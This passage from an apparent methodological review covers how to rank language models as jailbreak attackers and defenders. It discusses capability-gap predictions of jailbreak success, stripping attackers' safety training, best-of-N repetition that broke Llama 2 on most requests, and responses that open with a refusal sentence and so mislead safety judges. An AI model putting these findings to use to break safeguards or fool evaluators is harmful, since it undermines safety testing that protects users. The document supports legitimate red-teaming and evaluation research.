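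Pair effects also act as noise here, but they partly cancel out when a model meets many opponents. If ten models had skills and pair effects that varied as much as those in Amazon's third tournament, averaging over nine opponents would give a reliability of about 0.94 in each role, before accounting for sampling noise.

The number of models is a bigger problem. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation comes from transforming r to

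z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and transforming back. For ten models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from −0.19 to 0.86. The data would be compatible with a slight tendency to specialise or with two nearly identical rankings. It takes 16 models for the interval around 0.5 to exclude zero, and with 30 it still runs from 0.17 to 0.73. More attempts per cell don't help much, because they don't add models. With three models the formula divides by zero, so the fact that Opus led both roles in the matrix from Jain and colleagues says almost nothing about models in general.

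### General capability helps in both roles

Panfilov and colleagues ran the largest relevant study, with 22 open-weight models as attackers and 29 models as targets. They used four automated jailbreaking methods on 50 harmful requests. For each attacker-target pair, they kept the success rate of the best method, with up to 25 tries per request. They also measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

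More capable models were better attackers. The rank correlation between an attacker's average success rate and its MMLU-Pro score was above 0.84. Scores on the social-science questions predicted attack success better than scores on the science and engineering questions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest this may reflect the role of persuasion and psychological insight in attacks.

More capable models were also harder to break. A curve based on MMLU-Pro scores explained 83% of the variation in the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against each target. That figure excludes four early Llama models (three versions of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3), which were much more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's training made it refuse too readily, and that the Llama 3 model was trained against attacks. Later Llama models followed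 the general trend.

The researchers then predicted success from the *capability gap*, the logit of the attacker's MMLU-Pro score minus the logit of the target's. For each target, they fitted a line

logit(success rate) = k × gap + b.

The median line, leaving out the four early Llama models, had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. It gives these success rates:

| Capability gap | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
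| Success rate | .01 | .07 | .31 | .72 | .94 |

If this line held for every target, a model's attack skill and defence skill would both equal 1.73 times the logit of its MMLU-Pro score. The correlation between them would be 1, and a single rating with a role constant of −0.79 would describe the whole matrix. But the targets had different lines. The lines for Llama 3 lay further to the right, so an attacker needed a larger lead to succeed equally often. These shifts are differences in defence that MMLU-Pro doesn't explain, and they bring the correlation below 1.

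Panfilov and colleagues also removed the attackers' safety training, using about 1,500 harmful examples, but used the original versions as defenders. The study therefore links the attack skill of a modified model to the defence skill of the unmodified one. The closed models, including the most capable in the study, only defended, so there is no attack data at the top of the capability range.

### Persuaders and the persuaded

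Persuasion experiments more often use the same unmodified models in both roles. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had one model argue for a claim to another, which rated its agreement from 1 to 5 before and after. The score was the change in agreement as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. The claims were 961 debatable opinions and 817 wrong answers to factual questions.

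Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were about equally persuasive, and both were about 30% more effective than Claude 3 Haiku. But GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant than Llama to misinformation. The two models' persuasiveness would therefore not predict this difference in resistance.

The ranking of persuaders was fairly stable across kinds of claim and lengths of conversation, but the ranking of targets was not. On opinions, GPT-4o was the most resistant model when the persuader had one turn, but it gave in more than GPT-4o-mini in longer conversations. A single defence skill can't describe this, and the correlation between attack and defence skill may differ between kinds of claim. The misinformation results are closer to red teaming than the opinion results, because changing one's mind about a debatable opinion isn't clearly a failure.

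The roles can also reverse in long conversations. Bozdag and colleagues noticed that strong targets sometimes persuaded weak persuaders to change position. The target then reported agreeing with the persuader's new position, and its agreement fell once the researchers reminded it of the original claim. They think this inflated Claude 3 Haiku's score as a persuader of misinformation. An attacker's poor resistance to persuasion can therefore distort the measure of its attack skill.

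*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* describes four-turn conversations between eight models about 100 moral dilemmas. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their decisions in almost half of the dilemmas, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more resistant. The models differed much less as persuaders, so noise makes up a larger share of the observed differences in that role. This could make even a strong correlation between persuading and resisting persuasion look weak.

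One study suggests that good attackers tend to be poor defenders. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, the most effective persuaders, Mistral and Phi-3, were also the easiest to persuade, while a distilled DeepSeek model and the smaller Qwen models resisted well but persuaded poorly. The paper tentatively attributes this to some models reasoning more flexibly than others. A simpler possibility is that some of the smaller models neither argued well nor followed the arguments they received, so their lack of understanding looked like scepticism. However, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade.

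### Models that refuse to attack

Safety training can create a negative correlation between attack and defence scores even if it leaves attacking ability unchanged. Suppose two models each succeed in 60% of the attacks they attempt, but one refuses 5% of attack tasks and the other refuses 80%. Their measured attack success rates are 57% and 12%. If the training that makes the second model refuse also makes it harder to break, it will look like a defence specialist.

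Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, show how large this effect can be. They trained three models to attack GPT-4.1 and tested them on harmful requests held out from training. These are the success rates with one prompt per attack:

| Attacker | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 79.1% |

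Qwen3.5-9B, the only reasoning model of the three, was the worst attacker before training and tied for the best afterwards. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that reasoning models often recognise the task as adversarial and censor themselves, or overthink it and lose focus. In a cross-play matrix of the untrained models, this behaviour would have looked like a lack of attack skill.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily make it a better attacker. A version of Qwen2.5-14B without its safety training succeeded 22.5% of the time, no better than the original. A version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests succeeded 11.6% of the time over several turns, but 45.8% when it followed an established attack method. The modified attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' study also followed established methods, which may be why they did well. Measured attack skill depends on how much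 help the attacker gets, and some models may benefit more than others.

A lack of ability can cause a similar error in defense scores. Panfilov and colleagues cite research in which weak models often failed to produce harmful content because they weren't competent enough. If the judge requires a detailed, usable answer, such a model looks safe. It is probably a poor attacker, so including it lowers the correlation between attack and defense scores.

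A model's defence score may also reflect a filter that doesn't contribute to its attacks. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological hazards, and separated explicit refusals from requests that the provider's system silently dropped. Silent drops reached 78.6% in the most extreme case. A correlation between attack and defence that uses such scores partly reflects companies' filters.

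More detailed records would help with all of these problems. The arena built by Shen and colleagues logs whether the defence software blocked the attack or changed the reply, the target refused unaided, or the attack succeeded. When the software blocks an attack, the arena still scores the withheld reply, which shows how strong the attack was. Researchers could also log whether each attacker refused, wrote an invalid attack, or made a real attempt that failed.

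Whether refusals should count in a model's attack score depends on how people can access the model. If they can use it only through a company's service, refusing to attack is a real safeguard and belongs in the score. If its weights are downloadable, anyone can remove the refusals, so its success rate without them is more informative.

### Training one model for both roles

If attack and defence draw on the same knowledge, practising one should improve the other. *Self-play* training, in which attackers and defenders improve by competing, looks like a way to test this. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model writes attacks and then answers them. A classifier's verdict determines the model's reward in each role. Some of the prompts are harmless, so refusing everything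 is a poor strategy.

Training one model to both attack and defend through self-play produced a better defender than training on defence alone. For Qwen2.5-14B, one set of adversarial prompts succeeded 74.2% of the time before training, 51.4% after training against a fixed set of attacks, and 27.2% after self-play. But the self-play defender also faced new attacks throughout training, which could explain the improvement even if learning to attack didn't help the model defend.

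Methods that train separate models support this explanation. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared defenders based on Qwen2.5-7B, including one trained with their own method, AdvGRPO, and one trained with another method, AdvGame. These are the success rates of two sets of test attacks:

| Training method | Attacker and defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.8% | 85.9% |
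| Self-RedTeam | One model | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| AdvGRPO | Two models | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame | Two models | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The two methods that use separate models for attack and defense produced the most robust defenders, so a defender can benefit from a good attacker without learning to attack. The methods also differ in their algorithms and rewards, so the comparison doesn't show that sharing a model is harmful. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter attacker in AdvGRPO with a 14-billion-parameter one reduced the two rates to 4.7% and 21.2%, which suggests that the quality of the opposing attacks matters.

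The evidence on attack skill is less direct. Liu and colleagues report that attacks from a model trained through self-play were 17.8% more diverse than those from a model trained only to attack. The attack-only model used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% for the self-play model. Diverse attacks are useful for finding weaknesses, but diversity doesn't measure how often attacks succeed against a common set of defenders. Success rates during self-play don't measure this either, because the defender keeps changing.

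Developers can also improve attacking and defending independently. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) left the underlying model unchanged and trained two small sets of additional weights, one for attacking and one for defending. Each set improved its own role without affecting the other. OpenAI trained a dedicated attacker against a varied group of defenders and used its attacks to make GPT-5.6 more robust (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The correlation between attacking and defending ability therefore depends partly on how developers train their models, and would be lower in a pool with many such specialists than in a pool of general-purpose models.

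The opposite can happen if a pool contains models from before and after joint training. If the training improves both attack and defense, the two skills will be positively correlated across the pool, even if they are unrelated among models with the same training.

### Comparing equally capable models

A positive correlation may mean only that some models are more capable in general. The correlation would then be strong in a pool that ranges from small, old models to the latest large ones, and weak in a pool of similar models. Costa and Vicente's Mini-Mafia rankings fit this pattern. The rank correlation between deceiving as the mafioso and disclosing as the detective is 0.70 across all ten models but −0.20 among the six best mafiosos, although many of those ranks are too close to separate.

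A *partial correlation* estimates what remains at equal capability. If c is a measure of general capability, it is

[r(a,d) − r(a,c) × r(d,c)] / √{ [1 − r(a,c)²] × [1 − r(d,c)²] }.

Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.8 with attack skill and 0.6 with defence skill. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between the two skills. If the observed correlation is 0.50, the partial correlation controlling for capability is only 0.04. If it is 0.30, the partial correlation is −0.38, so among equally capable models, better attackers tend to be worse defenders.

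The partial correlation could plausibly be positive or negative. A model that knows many attacks may recognise them more easily, which would make the correlation positive. Safety training may strengthen a model's defence while making it less willing to attack, which would make it negative. If neither effect is large, differences in defence between equally capable models may mostly reflect how much effort their developers put into it.

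Current data fit the last explanation best but don't rule out the others. The early Llama models resisted attacks much better than other models of similar capability. Jin and colleagues found that hazardous knowledge increased within every model family over 41 months of releases, while defence improved in only some families. The correlations between knowledge, defence, and the severity of harmful answers ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With twelve models, even the 0.56 correlation has an approximate confidence interval from just below zero to 0.86. Knowledge is also not the same as attack skill, so these results are direct evidence only about defence.

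Answering this question directly would require testing the same checkpoints in both roles, measuring their capability separately, and recording every refusal to attack. An 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5 would require about 30 models, and a correlation of 0.3 would require about 86. Models from one developer often share training methods, so 30 models from five developers would provide less information than these figures assume. An imprecise capability test would also leave some of the effect of capability in the partial correlation.

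An experiment could test for a causal link with fewer models. Researchers would train three copies of one base model, one only to attack, one only to defend and one to do both, and leave a fourth without extra training. They would then test all four in both roles against the same outside opponents. If attack training alone improved defence, or defence training alone reduced attack success among the attempts the model didn't refuse, the two skills would be linked by more than general capability. Liu and colleagues have already trained attack-only and defence-only versions for their comparisons, so the main missing step is to test each in the other role. Repeating the experiment with several base models would show whether the link is general.

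## How much data and which controls does a trustworthy ranking need?

More data can fix a ranking based on too few attempts, but not one based on attempts that measured something other than attack and defence skill.

### How many attempts?

Suppose one attacker's true success rate is 50% and another's is 60%. To detect the gap, each attacker needs about this many independent attempts:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

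For a test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% *power*), z₂ is 0.84. These values give about 390 attempts each. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, automates this calculation.

In a round robin of ten models, researchers can spread an attacker's 390 attempts over its nine opponents, so comparing two row averages takes about 43 attempts per cell. Comparing two individual cells takes 390 attempts in each. Ten attackers form 45 pairs, and a simple correction for testing them all raises the requirement to about 820 attempts per attacker.

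Success rates near zero are much harder to compare. In each row below, the second attacker has 1.5 times the odds of the first, which is the same gap in attack skill:

| First attacker | Second attacker | Attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 390 |
| 10% | 14.3% | 910 |
| 5% | 7.3% | 1,700 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 8,000 |

*ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya et al., 2025) had 13 models play seven games against one another. In one game, an attacker tried to make a defender reveal a password. Most models guarded it successfully, and only a few, mostly reasoning models such as o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1, ever extracted it. Such results can show that attacks rarely work, but they can barely rank the other attackers, because nearly all tie at zero.

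Newer tables are less empty than that old one. In the 2026 matrix from Jain and colleagues, attackers won 11% of battles. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allowed 1,000 tries per goal, and three attack methods each broke GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B on 72–100% of goals. Rates near 100% are as uninformative as rates near zero, so evaluators should use a pilot run to find goals and limits that put most cells in between.

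### Repeated attempts on the same goals

Attempts on the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, because some goals are easier than others. If researchers try each of G goals m times and the results within a goal have a correlation of ρ, the attempts are worth

G × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 50 goals and a correlation of 0.3, this gives:

| Tries per goal | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
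|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total attempts | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Equivalent independent attempts | 50 | 77 | 114 | 135 | 163 |

Repeating these 50 goals can never give researchers more information than 167 independent attempts would, but adding new goals can. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in ordinary benchmarks with groups of related questions. Accounting for these groups made standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times as large on three of the benchmarks.

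Using the same goals for every attacker recovers some of the lost precision, because a hard goal lowers every attacker's success rate, so the effect of its difficulty partly cancels out in the comparison. Suppose two attackers' underlying success rates on individual goals have a correlation of 0.8. Fifty shared goals, tried ten times each, are then just enough to detect a gap of 10 percentage points with 80% power. If each attacker had its own 50 goals, the smallest detectable gap would be about 17 points.

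Researchers can estimate the margin of error by resampling goals. They draw 50 goals at random with replacement, keep every attacker's and defender's results on each goal drawn, and recalculate the scores. After 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of the gap between two models' scores estimates the standard error of that gap. Resampling individual attempts instead would treat all 500 as independent and make the margin too narrow.

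A ranking can look certain or uncertain depending on what is resampled. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, ranked 15 models on a knowledge test with 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. The models separated clearly when the unit was the individual answer, treated as independent, or the prompt wording. When the unit was the subject, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. For the same reason, a red-teaming study should use goals as the unit if its ranking is meant to hold for new goals.

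### Intervals for ranks

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a way to find each model's possible ranks, which a margin of error on its score doesn't directly show. The method tests every pair of models and corrects for the number of tests. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

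Applying this to Amazon's third tournament, with the conversations treated as independent, gives:

| Official rank | Attacker's average | Possible ranks | Defender's average | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.7% | 1 | 14.6% | 1–2 |
| 2 | 26.1% | 2 | 17.1% | 1–2 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 3–4 | 25.0% | 3–4 |
| 4 | 17.0% | 3–4 | 26.3% | 3–4 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 5 | 50.8% | 5 |

Even with 1,000 conversations per team, the success rates don't show which defender was best. If similar conversations tended to end the same way, and this raised the sampling variance by 60%, the intervals for the last two attackers would overlap as well. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two models "statistically unresolved" when the corrected interval for their difference includes zero.

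Each model's rank interval should come from pairwise tests rather than from the range of ranks it gets across the resamples. In simulations, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, found that the resampled ranges work when all models differ. When some models are tied, those ranges contain the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from pairwise tests. The correction for multiple comparisons should also cover all the models together, because a guarantee that holds for one model chosen in advance doesn't support a claim about whichever model came first.

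With enough data, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. Researchers can avoid ranking models on such gaps by choosing a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and testing whether the gap exceeds it.

Pairs of models with similar ratings need most of the games. In Game Arena, Plomecka and colleagues stopped scheduling games between two models once their order was clear. Pairs within 40 Elo points used 96% of their maximum number of games, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. Stopping early saved about 62% of the games, but 48 of the 741 pairs were still unresolved after 147,015 games. In a cross-play matrix, stopping early gives cells different numbers of attempts, which can change the ratings if some models do much better or worse against particular opponents than their ratings suggest. Setting a minimum number of attempts for every cell limits this risk.

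### One try or many?

The limit on tries can change which attacker ranks first because some attackers gain more from repetition than others. Suppose attacker P always succeeds on 30% of goals and never on the rest, while attacker Q has a 10% chance on every goal:

| Success rate | One try | Any of 4 tries | Any of 15 tries | All of 4 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Q | 10% | 34% | 79% | 0.01% |

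P gains nothing from repeated tries because its results have a within-goal correlation of 1, while Q, with a correlation of 0, gains as much as possible. "Any of 15" is the right measure if one failure does all the harm and the attacker can keep trying. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead requires all tries to succeed, because it measures how reliable an attack is.

Feng and colleagues found a reversal like this in real data. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the method ADV-LLM beat Text Augmentation on the first try but had fallen behind by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, Text Augmentation had broken the model on 93% of goals and ADV-LLM on 75%.

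They explain such reversals by assuming that success rates vary across goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unbroken after N tries is then roughly

C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant and α is small if many goals are almost impossible for the attacker. If α is 0.5, ten times as many tries cut the unbroken share to about a third. From 100 tries per goal, this formula predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Applying 1 − (1 − p)^N to each goal's observed rate gave an error of 12.0 points, mainly because it assumes that a goal with no successes so far will never have one.

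Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first could succeed with any of 392 responses and the second had only one. They also tested repetition alone by sending the original requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times, with highly random outputs. This succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best published attack on that model had scored 88%, under a slightly different judge, and many others had scored below 60%. A matrix that allows many tries should therefore include a baseline attacker that only repeats the request.

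### When the judge's errors differ by model

If a judge correctly flags a share t of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, a true success rate of p appears on average as

t × p + f × (1 − p).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two defenders both fail 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of each one's responses, yet their measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first defender's failures and 16% of its other responses, but 90% and 30% for the second. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a comparison is fair.

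Researchers who know the error rates can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed rate − f) / (t − f).

The correction doesn't restore lost precision. Even if the first pair of error rates applied to every model, a true gap of 10 points would show up as 6, and detecting it would take about 1,090 attempts instead of 390.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that a dedicated classifier detected 97% of successful jailbreaks, while three general language models used as judges detected between 6% and 65%. Adding one refusal sentence before a harmful response often changed the language models' verdicts, so a defender that refuses before complying could get an undeservedly good score.

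*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses human labels to show that judges' errors also depend on the combination of attack and defender. On responses to direct requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger of two Gemma models. These figures understate judges' general accuracy because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, but those are the responses that determine a success rate. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. That attack tried up to 10,000 times per goal, which gave the judge many chances to err. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100 harmless responses would produce at least one false success 63% of the time.

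Adding more judges is not a reliable solution, because on some requests in the study nearly all the judges agreed and were often wrong. It is better to have people label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged responses for each attacker and each defender. Labeling about 100 flagged responses is enough to estimate the share that are real successes to within roughly 8 percentage points.

### What stopped the attack?

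A matrix needs a usefulness test, like those at SaTML and Amazon, to catch defenders that win by refusing everything. Ideally, the test includes harmless requests that resemble the attackers' goals. Suppose one defender stops 99% of attacks but refuses 30% of harmless requests, while another stops 97% and refuses 2%. The gap between the logits of the two rates is 5.4 for the first defender and 7.4 for the second. The second is therefore better at telling attacks from harmless requests, and the first stops more attacks only because it is stricter.

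Software outside the model causes a similar problem. The ACEA arena logs what stopped each attack, so Shen and colleagues can calculate an *attributed defence rate*, which counts only the rounds that the software stopped at its input gate or output filter. The minimal defence that had a perfect record without blocking anything scores 0% on this measure. Another defence blocked all six attacks at the input gate and scores 100% on both measures.

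They also ran one attacker against four versions of the defence software, placed in front of different models. These are the attack success rates over 30 rounds, with the GPT-4o column averaging three runs:

| Software (size of its own model) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage (large) | 0% | 3.3% | – | 0% |
| Three-stage (small) | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |
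| Minimal (large) | 4.4% | 0% | – | 63.3% |
| Minimal (small) | 13.3% | 0% | 3.3% | 70.0% |

The arena had not recorded which models it was protecting, so Shen and colleagues inferred them from request logs, with weaker evidence for Gemini and Gemma. All four versions of the defence software look almost equally good in front of Gemini. The minimal version is visibly weak only in front of Ministral, which is easily broken. A ranking of defence software therefore needs tests with a permissive model behind it.

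The 13.3% success rate is the average of three runs, which had rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If every round independently had a 13.3% chance of success, a run of 30 rounds would have no successes only about 1% of the time. The attacker learned from earlier rounds, so an early success or failure may have affected the rest of the run. When attackers learn this way, researchers should repeat whole runs and resample those runs rather than individual rounds.

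### Elo intervals that include judge error

Most published uncertainty intervals cover only sampling noise. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where a language model judge compares responses, changing the judge moved Gemini 2.5 from second place to eighth. Its win rate fell from 79% to 49%, although the stated margins were only about 2 points.

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* describes intervals that also cover disagreement between judges and people. Eight language models judged pairs of responses from 55 models that people had already rated. The judges ranked the models in mostly the right order but exaggerated the gaps between them, with an average error of 45.9 Elo points. The usual method counts a narrow preference as a full win, even though judges and people agreed only 53% of the time when the judge's two scores were close. Replacing each win or loss with a probability based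 on the score gap, calibrated on human votes, cut the error to 17.9 points.

The next step, called *conformal prediction*, turns past errors into an interval:

1. For models with both kinds of rating, divide the gap between the judge's rating and the human rating by the judge rating's standard error.
2. Find the value that about 90% of these ratios don't exceed.
3. Multiply a new model's standard error by that value, and add and subtract the result from its rating.

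With the calibrated probabilities, these intervals were 39–70% narrower than with plain wins and losses, and still contained the human rating at least 92% of the time. The guarantee assumes that new models resemble the old ones, which may not be true for new model families or new kinds of prompts. The guarantee also doesn't correct for judges whose preferences are non-transitive.

The same method could work for attack and defence ratings if people labelled enough conversations to rate some of the models from those labels. With only ten models rated this way, a 90% interval would depend entirely on the largest error among them.

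### Keeping ratings comparable over time

Ratings measure only differences in skill, so adding a model can change every other model's rating. If three attackers have skills of 0, 1 and 2 and ratings must average zero, their ratings are −1, 0 and 1. Adding an attacker with a skill of 5 changes those ratings to −2, −1 and 0, even though the three attackers' skills haven't changed.

Fixed reference opponents keep the rating scale from drifting as new models join. As Game Arena grew from 23 models to 39, Plomecka and colleagues held the average rating of a group of unchanged models constant. No model in that group moved by more than one place relative to the others. Individual ratings can still shift, and GPT-5.5's fell from 311 to 284 as new opponents arrived and the software around some models changed.

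A cross-play matrix needs reference defenders to fix the attack scale and reference attackers to fix the defence scale. Models with downloadable weights suit both roles, because companies can update or withdraw the models they host. Each role needs several references, since the pair effects of a single one would distort every new rating. If pair effects are as large as in Amazon's tournament, with a standard deviation of 0.86 logits, averaging over nine references reduces the distortion to about 0.29 logits. The references should also range from weak to strong, so that some cells stay away from 0% and 100%.

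Developers may train against well-known references, which would make their models look better than they are. Organisers can keep some references private and replace the others gradually, running old and new ones side by side for a while. If they save every conversation, they can rescore the old ones when they change the judge.

### What a published ranking should report

- the full matrix, with the number of goals and attempts in each cell, and whether it includes self-attacks
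- the exact versions of the models, their surrounding software and any filters
- the limit on tries, with success rates for one try as well as for the full limit
- the judge's error rates for each attacker and each defender, checked against human labels
- how often each defender refused harmless requests, and how often each attacker refused to attack
- what stopped each failed attack
- the range of possible ranks for each model, and whether the researchers resampled goals, runs or attempts
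- the reference opponents, and any changes to them or the judge since the last ranking
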